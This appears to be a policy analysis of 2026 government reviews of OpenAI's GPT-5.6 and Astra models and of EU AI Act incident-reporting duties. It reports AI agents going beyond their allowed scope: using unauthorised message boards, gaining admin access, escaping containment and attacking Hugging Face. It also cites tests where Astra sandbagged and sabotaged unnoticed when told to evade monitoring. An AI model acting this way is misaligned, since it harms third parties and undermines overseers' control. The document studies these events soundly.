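According to Altman, OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 because of the review. He told CNBC that when the government's testers found something, the company would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was worth keeping. He did not describe any of the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found a serious weakness or the changes mostly adjusted what the model would refuse. He also called the government's technical capability impressive. That is encouraging, but he may have had reason to praise the reviewers, since he was speaking on launch day and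 expected to take his next model through the same process soon.

Nobody published criteria for passing the review. The threshold in the executive order determines which models are covered but does not specify what a covered model must do to be released. It is also unclear whether the NSA ever designated GPT-5.6 as covered. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, but a comparison with another company's product is hard to apply to the next model. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the same week as OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Without a public threshold, outsiders could not check whether those models fell below the government's bar or whether officials treated them differently.

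Critics saw this as a form of licensing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the system informal licensing without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan add that on its first day in office, the administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement for companies to submit safety tests, which it considered too burdensome. Under that requirement, companies would at least have known in advance what they had to submit.

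### OpenAI's objection and the case for review

OpenAI objected mainly to the restrictions on who could use the model. In its statement of 26 June, it argued that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to object. The Next Web points out that each week of the preview gave rivals time to court the business customers OpenAI wanted.

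The order provides for developers and officials to choose trusted partners together, so Quartz is only partly right to describe the customer list as going beyond the voluntary framework. The order does not, however, provide for delaying a general release until officials are satisfied. OpenAI agreed to that delay, but only just after Commerce had shown what it could do to a company that displeased it.

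One argument for reviewing a model before release is that it is hard to withdraw afterward. The recall of Fable 5 cut off every customer worldwide, whereas a weakness found during a preview with 20 partners is far less disruptive to fix. Officials told Reuters that early access let them look for threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a tool was in wide use. Government testers may also know about attackers' methods from classified sources that OpenAI's staff cannot see.

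Altman accepted much of this argument. He told CNBC that a company offering powerful models widely has to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". He wanted the process to be understandable, fair and quick. At thirteen days, it was fairly quick, but it is hard to call it understandable when the two sides could not agree on whether the government had approved anything. Its fairness to other developers depends on criteria that outsiders have not seen.

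The government does not need to choose customers to do any of this. CAISI could have tested GPT-5.6 during a fixed period while OpenAI picked its own early users. A list of approved customers would make more sense if the main worry were foreign spies or criminals obtaining the model during the preview, but that worry would remain after a public launch.

### What was happening inside OpenAI during the review

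While officials tested GPT-5.6, agents running on OpenAI's other models were acting outside their assigned scope. The table shows both sequences of events side by side.

| Date in 2026 | Review of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 24 May | | Agents make test edits on a public wiki page, then begin posting on DseWiki |
| Late May | | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
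| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | |
| 26 June | The limited preview begins | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service |
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 2 July | | The recorded DseWiki activity ends |
| 5 July | | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| 7 July | Axios reports the clearance | |
| 9 July | Public launch | An agent breaks into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
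| 11 to 13 July | | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

The dates for the wikis come from Willison and the Nightingale researchers, and most of the other dates in the right-hand column come from OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after the launch, so no reviewer could have considered it, but there were earlier warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that responders to the alert of 27 June traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The alert came the day after the preview began and ten days before the reported clearance.

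It is not known whether OpenAI told CAISI or any other reviewer about these events before 9 July. OpenAI's August account of the incident does not mention informing them, and no government body appears to have addressed the question. The people leading the response to the 5 July incident had not understood what the earlier observations meant, so they could hardly have briefed US officials on them properly, and the lack of any mention is not evidence of concealment.

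It is less clear whether OpenAI could have told reviewers about the DseWiki activity. The Next Web reports that OpenAI officials knew of it weeks before it became public, but if they first learned of it in August, the company could not have told reviewers in June or July. Visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI suggest that someone there may have known by early July, but not that the people dealing with CAISI did.

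Reviewers might not have asked about the warning signs either, since these involved research models that OpenAI did not plan to sell. The executive order concerned a model's cyber capabilities, and OpenAI's published safeguards for GPT-5.6 mostly concerned customers who might misuse it. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support information-sharing, but does not specify in its announcement whether developers must report what their unreleased models do during internal tests.

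Still, the information would have been useful. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol later played a smaller part. Its agents reproduced one of the attack methods and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A reviewer who had known in June that agents at OpenAI were getting around the limits of their test environment would have had an obvious reason to check whether Sol did the same. That check would require observing how the model behaves over long tasks when nobody is trying to misuse it, which is different from testing whether its filters stop a hostile customer.

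OpenAI was slow to tell parts of the government about other incidents that summer. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, the company said in late September that it had notified several agencies "in recent weeks" about its agents' activity on their sites. One was the Commerce Department, where an agent had used login details found online to retrieve public Census data. OpenAI said none of these events was a breach, but Altman admitted the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked. These delays show that a notice could take a long time to arrive, but they do not establish what CAISI knew in July.

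### After the Hugging Face disclosure

No source reports that officials reopened the clearance after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and GPT-5.6 stayed on sale. Formally withdrawing permission would have been awkward for the White House, which says it never granted any. But the administration had other options, since CAISI's agreements allow it to assess models after release, and Commerce could have sent OpenAI an export-control letter like the one it had sent Anthropic. Whether CAISI tested Sol again is not public.

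There were reasons to leave the model on sale. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack, and the agents lacked many of the public product's protections. OpenAI later tested how often a model would try to compromise computer infrastructure during the same hacking exercise, and found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If that figure is right, customers faced a much smaller risk than the incident alone would suggest. But OpenAI took the measurement itself, after the incident and on one exercise, and it would have been sensible for CAISI to check it.

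The government instead became a larger customer. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that GPT-5.6 was available for federal work through ChatGPT Enterprise by 4 August. That service was already authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud products. On 10 September, six days after the DseWiki story broke, OpenAI and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, announced a wider agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the agreement waives the licence fee, usually $15 per user per month, and halves the cost of usage for federal, state, local and tribal governments.

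## Release decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 and six weeks after admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack. By then the administration had reviewed Astra under its testing framework. But OpenAI itself imposed the delays and restrictions that outsiders can trace, and it also decided later that month not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

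### An unpublished testing framework

The White House went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller AI companies on 4 August, three days after the deadline set by the June executive order. It is unclear whether the companies saw a final text. Forlini (2026) called it the current draft in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, while Gioino (2026) wrote of a finished framework the same day in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. A month later, the administration had used the framework on Astra, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

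The White House does not plan to publish the document. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that only the participating companies would learn the details. Outsiders know little beyond what is in the executive order. Google did not wait for the framework and said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get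 a head start.

Officials have good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. Publishing the test questions that measure how well a model attacks computer systems could help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as who makes the decision, how long they have, and what happens if a model does badly. Without that information, nobody outside the process can tell whether Astra passed.

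### OpenAI's warning of 7 August

Three days after the Washington meeting, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. The term comes from the company's own Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
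- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

GPT-5.6 Sol had been one level lower, at High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before the announcement, after a few days of testing.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and limits on network access. It began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt risky activity. It also promised to test the model's capabilities with government agencies and selected safety organisations, and to recommend security controls to outside testers. Recommending controls was an obvious step after several models had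 broken into real companies during a contractor's exercises that summer.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This requirement constrains OpenAI, but the company wrote the framework and can amend it.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the slower pace to the Hugging Face attack and the early results from Astra. The company had paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the attack. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the main run on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September. OpenAI said Astra had played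 no part in the attack.

### How strong the evidence for "Critical" was

OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said at a briefing that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

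Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, was its most eye-catching result but also one of the weakest as evidence, because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published at launch, describes a case where the model failed on the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

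In longer exercises, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used web browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

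Irregular, the contractor involved in several of the summer's incidents, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both sets of results can be right because Irregular's targets and conditions differed from OpenAI's. They suggest that Astra was close enough to the Critical threshold for reasonable testers to disagree. OpenAI took the more cautious reading even though it meant a delay.

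Irregular also told OpenAI that it had run these tests without public internet access. Anthropic had wrongly believed the same about its own exercises with Irregular. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it checked Irregular's claim.

### OpenAI's decision to release

OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. On 3 September the company gave a limited number of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, access to Astra, and planned to add it to ChatGPT and its other products over the following days. *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the release was delayed by several weeks.

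Ordinary users got a model that refuses most advanced cyber work. The stronger functions would go first to a small group of testers, then to vetted defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI tested Astra on writing code that demonstrates a flaw can be exploited, which defenders use to decide what to repair first. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The company admitted that the safeguards would at first block more legitimate work than it wanted.

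OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not take out-of-scope actions on its own, which was the problem at Hugging Face. Some of its tests copied the summer's events by placing easily attacked systems near a hard task or including a message board that other agents seemed to be using. The table gives results from the system card and its later appendix.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
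|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests designed to trick it | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack nearby systems during a hard hacking task | 59.6% | 0% |
| Tried to communicate with apparent fellow agents on a message board | 84% | 27% |
| Took a specified unauthorised action after finding the board | 52% | 0% |
| Showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test, on replayed coding tasks | 2.56% | 8.83% |
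| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first four rows show a large improvement. OpenAI ran the test involving nearby systems without its usual cyber safeguards, so the change on that test came from the model, not a filter. But the last two rows make the other results harder to trust. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work, and one that can control how it writes its reasoning may be able to keep signs of misbehaviour out of the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read.

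OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that when testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that it had asked for this behaviour and had found no sign of hidden codes in the model's reasoning. Six days later, it revised the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

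OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers. The system reads an agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or stop a task. Because it runs alongside the agent, a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes. It cannot automatically pause some requests that come through other companies' software.

OpenAI made a strong and unusually detailed case for restricting Astra's cyber functions. Its case that the model would stay within scope was weaker, because it relied mostly on tests that OpenAI had designed and run itself, and the model was better than its predecessor at noticing tests. An independent reviewer with good access could have helped a great deal.

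### What US officials did about Astra

The clearest public evidence of an American review is Altman's interview with Axios on the eve of the launch. He confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, called it a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." In its report on the interview, Axios did not say which agency tested the model, what it found, or whether it asked for any changes. CAISI is the natural candidate because of its agreement with OpenAI, but Altman did not name it.

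The length of the review is unclear too. OpenAI promised on 7 August, less than four weeks before the launch, to work with agencies on testing, but that work may have started earlier. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the launch-day safety overview mentions any government approval.

This is a marked change from GPT-5.6, when White House offices asked for a delay and OpenAI announced that the government had given it a green light. For Astra, OpenAI gave its own reasons for every delay and restriction, and no official has publicly claimed credit for any of them. Officials may still have made requests, since the framework is secret and OpenAI may have complied without describing the changes, as it did in July. UK AISI, which also tested Astra before release, did publish some of its findings later in September.

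On 2 September, the day before the launch, Commerce Secretary Lutnick interviewed Altman on stage at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Lutnick's department contains both CAISI and the office that had suspended Anthropic's models in June. The amicable interview was not clearance, but it suggested some public approval, since Lutnick probably would not have held it then if he had objected to the launch.

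### OpenAI's September pause

By 25 September OpenAI had again stopped much of its most advanced work. It said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Press accounts disagree about why OpenAI paused training. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, tied the pause to agents' activity on US government websites over the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed only hours earlier. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* cites OpenAI's report of a more recent trigger: on 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that run. The second explanation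 is more convincing because it comes from the company's report and because a new containment failure is a better reason to stop work at once than events from months earlier. It also means the controls OpenAI tightened in August failed within weeks.

The pause did not cover everything built on Astra. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

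OpenAI alone set the condition for resuming work, and President Trump did not make the pause government policy. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was shelving the release over safety concerns. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

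OpenAI had presented this same quality as an improvement in the original Astra less than a month before. The failure suggests that good behaviour in one version does not necessarily carry over to the next. The company deserves credit for catching the problem in testing, before the public had access to the model.

OpenAI reportedly made the decision because of its own testing, not because an authority requested it. It is unclear whether any agency received the results, which the voluntary framework did not oblige OpenAI to share. Government review happens because a company wants to release a model, so when a company finds a model too risky to release, officials lose their main occasion to review it. Staff can still train and use such a model internally, as happened with the models behind the Hugging Face attack. The framework gives officials no right to see these cases, although they would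 learn the most from them.

### The White House Accord and what followed

On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls on their AI work, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

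A permanent external auditor could still be useful. Unlike the investigators OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face attack, it might see problems as they develop and check whether a company has met its own conditions for ending a pause. Its usefulness would depend on what it can see, who chooses it, and whether it may report to the government over the company's objection. Unless the accord is legally binding, embarrassment is the only certain penalty for a company that dislikes the auditor's findings and limits its access or leaves the accord.

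Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. This moved AI oversight further toward officials who do much of their work in secret, a shift Trahan had criticised in August. Clayton may be able to obtain classified evidence about threats more easily than a civilian agency could. But when he took the post, he had no licensing law to apply, and the accord gave him nothing to enforce.

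Developers continued to restrict their most dangerous models through their own access schemes. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised research into software flaws, and rated it Critical too. OpenAI first offered it to selected customers in Daybreak Red, a tier for work that imitates real attacks. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, without deployment safety instructions, the model went out of scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that OpenAI approved the customers, and does not mention officials taking part.

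## Whether EU law required the Hugging Face attack to be reported

US officials relied mostly on what developers chose to tell them, while the EU had a statute with a reporting duty. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified European authorities about the attack on Hugging Face. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July. But lawyers and officials disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack, or whether a developer could lawfully leave a similar one unreported.

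### The duty to report

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). GPT-5.6 Sol's training very probably exceeded that threshold.

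*When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, points out that this duty is unusual because it falls on the maker of the model. Most European rules on cyber incidents place the duty on the organisation that was attacked. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that learns of a personal data breach normally has 72 hours to notify its regulator. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. Both laws apply whether the attacker was a person or a machine, but they would not usually require OpenAI to report a break-in at another company.

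Article 55 was in force at the time of the attack. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025 for models released after that date, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. OpenAI could therefore have owed a report in July 2026, although the Commission could not yet have fined it for failing to send one.

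### Whether the attack caused a listed harm

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. Under point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, an AI system must have malfunctioned or been involved in an incident, and this must have caused, directly or indirectly, at least one of four harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
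- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

No deaths or injuries from the attack have been reported. The critical infrastructure category also fits poorly, because a platform for sharing models and datasets probably does not count as critical infrastructure, and the disruption would have to be both serious and irreversible. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and, according to HSF Kramer, found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

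A more promising argument that OpenAI had to report is based on fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the GDPR exists to protect it. The agents reached some internal datasets and access credentials. If any of these contained personal data, there was probably a personal data breach, which can be accidental under the GDPR. The breach would be an infringement only if someone had also failed to meet a legal obligation, such as Hugging Face's duty to secure its systems or OpenAI's duty to have a lawful basis for handling people's data. HSF Kramer concluded in late July that the classification would depend on facts still under investigation. At the time, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

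One could argue that the attack caused serious harm to property, but this argument is weaker. Hugging Face had to pay to replace credentials, close the flaw and hire outside forensic specialists. Article 3 does not define "property" or say when harm to it becomes serious. Treating these costs as serious harm to property would read the phrase too broadly, and would make almost any successful intrusion into a large company reportable.

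Causation is a smaller obstacle. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an indirect link between an AI system and the harm is enough, as when a system's incorrect medical analysis harms a patient only after a later clinical decision. The draft guidance concerns a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems, so it applies to OpenAI only by analogy. If the analogy holds, later harm from the stolen credentials could also count.

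Fischer and Presta examined the same categories in November and found that the definition arguably does not cover the attack. On the published facts, that is the better reading of the four categories taken alone, though evidence that personal data was exposed could change it. The difficulty is that the definition judges seriousness by outcome. Hundreds of agents broke into a company's servers, but the legal classification may depend on how quickly the company stopped them and what was stored there. An identical attack on a hospital could have been reportable immediately.

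### Systems and models

The definition is also awkward because it covers incidents involving an AI *system*, whereas Article 55 imposes its duty on providers of AI *models*. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI system is one built on a general-purpose model. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a model inside it.

Despite the mismatch, the more natural reading is that a model's provider must report when a system running on its model causes one of the listed harms. A strict reading could leave the provider with nothing to report, because a model by itself is not a system and cannot have a "serious incident". A court would probably avoid that reading because it would make part of Article 55 pointless.

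The Hugging Face attack fits that reading fairly easily. OpenAI had connected its models to software that let them run commands and work through long tasks, and the combination meets the Act's broad definition of an AI system: a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. OpenAI also developed the models and set up the tests, so there was no second company to hold responsible. The mismatch would matter more if a customer had built the agents on OpenAI's model and OpenAI knew little about them.

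### The exclusion for testing before release

Many objections to a reporting duty rest on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters relied on Article 2(8) to argue that the attack probably falls outside the reporting regime. He reasoned that the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. He considered this gap structural, because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release.

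The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the attack is hard to describe as such testing, even though the agents attacked a real company. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI was trying to test its models inside a closed environment, and it was not checking legal compliance. It did not choose Hugging Face as a test site, and it neither intended the containment failure nor knew about it.

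A better argument is that the attack was not testing. The exclusion covers an activity, and the activity OpenAI had planned was confined to its test environment. On this view, the exercise was exempt, but the break-in that began during it was an unlawful intrusion and was not exempt. The Commission appears to hold a similar position. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

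The official's view makes practical sense, because people outside the laboratory need the same protection whether or not the model that harms them is on sale, but it is harder to find in the text of the Act. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first making it available there, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which does not describe a model that escapes. The phrase "significant impact on the Union market" appears in the definition of systemic risk, but the Act uses that definition to classify models, not to decide when a laboratory test becomes subject to regulation. In the quoted remark, the official also does not explain what effect the attack had on the EU market, given that Hugging Face is based in the United States.

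Some legal experts disagree with the official and say the Act does not apply to these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which cites a Euronews report. Punto Informatico adds that the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol matters

In its first disclosure of the attack, OpenAI named two models, an unreleased one and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had made generally available on 9 July, two days before the attack began. People who argue that the testing exclusion covers the attack usually treat it as the work of the unreleased model alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, for instance, notes that the model chiefly responsible never went on sale.

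The exclusion had probably ended for Sol. Article 2(8) covers testing before a model reaches the market, and Sol was on sale from 9 July, assuming that the launch included the EU. OpenAI could reply that the Sol it evaluated was a different model from the one customers used, because the evaluated version had reduced safeguards. But the European Commission rejected that kind of distinction a year earlier in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large training run that gives the model its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, before or after launch, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

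Sol played only a small part in the attack, so a report covering only what Sol did would describe some copied data and a repeated attack method, and would omit most of what happened. Sol's actions alone are even less likely to amount to one of the four listed harms. A sensible regulator would want a full account of the attack, but it is less certain that Sol's involvement gives the AI Office a legal right to one.

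The guidelines might also extend the duty to report to the unreleased model, which was the main attacker. If OpenAI developed it from the same original training run as a model on the market, the Commission would treat the two as one model. If it came from its own training run and was never placed on the market, this argument fails. The Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market, so the unreleased model would have no provider. The AI Office has good reason to ask OpenAI which training run the model came from, and OpenAI could easily answer.

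Article 55 could also be read to require OpenAI to report any serious incident it caused. It requires providers to report "serious incidents" without expressly limiting them to those caused by a released model, and OpenAI was already the provider of several models on the EU market. But this reading would make the testing exclusion almost meaningless for large developers, while a newcomer with no models on the market could still rely on it.

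Legal commentators disagree about whether the attack had to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which Herbosch (2026) wrote with Hannes Bastians for the legal site Lawfare, has a subtitle stating that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article when they suggest that the definition would not cover the attack. Their own reading of the harms does not depend on that citation, but the Lawfare article should not count as a second opinion against a duty to report.

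An argument based on Sol would also fail to cover later incidents. If the same agents had attacked Hugging Face in May, before anyone outside OpenAI's testing arrangements could use Sol, the AI Office could not have used Sol to get around the exclusion, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

### What the Code of Practice adds

OpenAI had also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which describes how providers can comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A company without proof that its model caused the incident is still covered if it suspects that this is reasonably likely.

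| Result of the incident | Listed in the Act's definition? | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | No | 5 days |
| Death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Yes | 15 days |
| Infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

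The attack on Hugging Face clearly falls under the second row. OpenAI's staff linked the intrusion to the company's agents on 20 July, so the first report would have been due by 25 July, unless exceptional circumstances justified a delay. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July did not count as this report, because the Code requires the report to go to the AI Office. The Commission said that OpenAI had briefed it by 31 July, but this does not show that OpenAI submitted a complete report on time.

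The first report must contain seven things, to the best of the company's knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
- what material is available on the model's part in the incident;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The company may say that it does not yet have some of this information. While the incident remains unresolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks. A first report on 25 July would have made the first update due by 22 August. The incident is resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm where possible and to deal with the wider risk. The final report is due within 60 days of that point. By then the company must have supplied a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that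 contributed to them and any safeguards that failed. It must keep its records for at least five years.

The final report must also cover related patterns, which may include data on "near misses", situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The warning signs at OpenAI in May and June, when agents found unauthorised ways to communicate and to reach the internet, look like near misses. The Code does not require companies to report near misses separately when they happen, but a near miss can require a company to reassess its whole safety framework, as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a compliance training firm. A signatory that followed the Code closely would therefore have had reason to review its safeguards before July, even though the AI Office might have heard nothing.

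These reports could give officials far more information than a press release would, but they are still the company's own account. GovAI points out that the EU regime does not require an independent investigation, so the AI Office may receive a root cause analysis that nobody outside the company has checked.

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks does not settle the dispute, because the Act's definition does not list cybersecurity breaches and the Code's glossary provides that the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict. OpenAI could argue that the deadline applies only to a cyberattack that also causes one of the four harms the Act lists. The Commission could answer that this reading would leave the deadline with little purpose, since most attacks that caused those harms would already fall under another of the Code's deadlines. OpenAI would have the better argument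 from the Act's text, although the Commission's reading better reflects what the Code's drafters wanted.

Hennis suggests that a company might report a doubtful case anyway, because the Code recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. His example was OpenAI's report on the German wiki DseWiki, where the harm was much slighter than at Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had publicly accepted that its disclosure practices needed to improve, and arguing for a narrow definition of a serious incident would have looked bad. A developer under less public pressure might well argue for one.

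### How much the Commission's guidelines count

The Commission has tried to resolve some of the ambiguity through guidance, which Fischer and Presta write has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. If a court accepted that position, the question of harm would be simple, and the dispute would mainly be about whether the models were covered.

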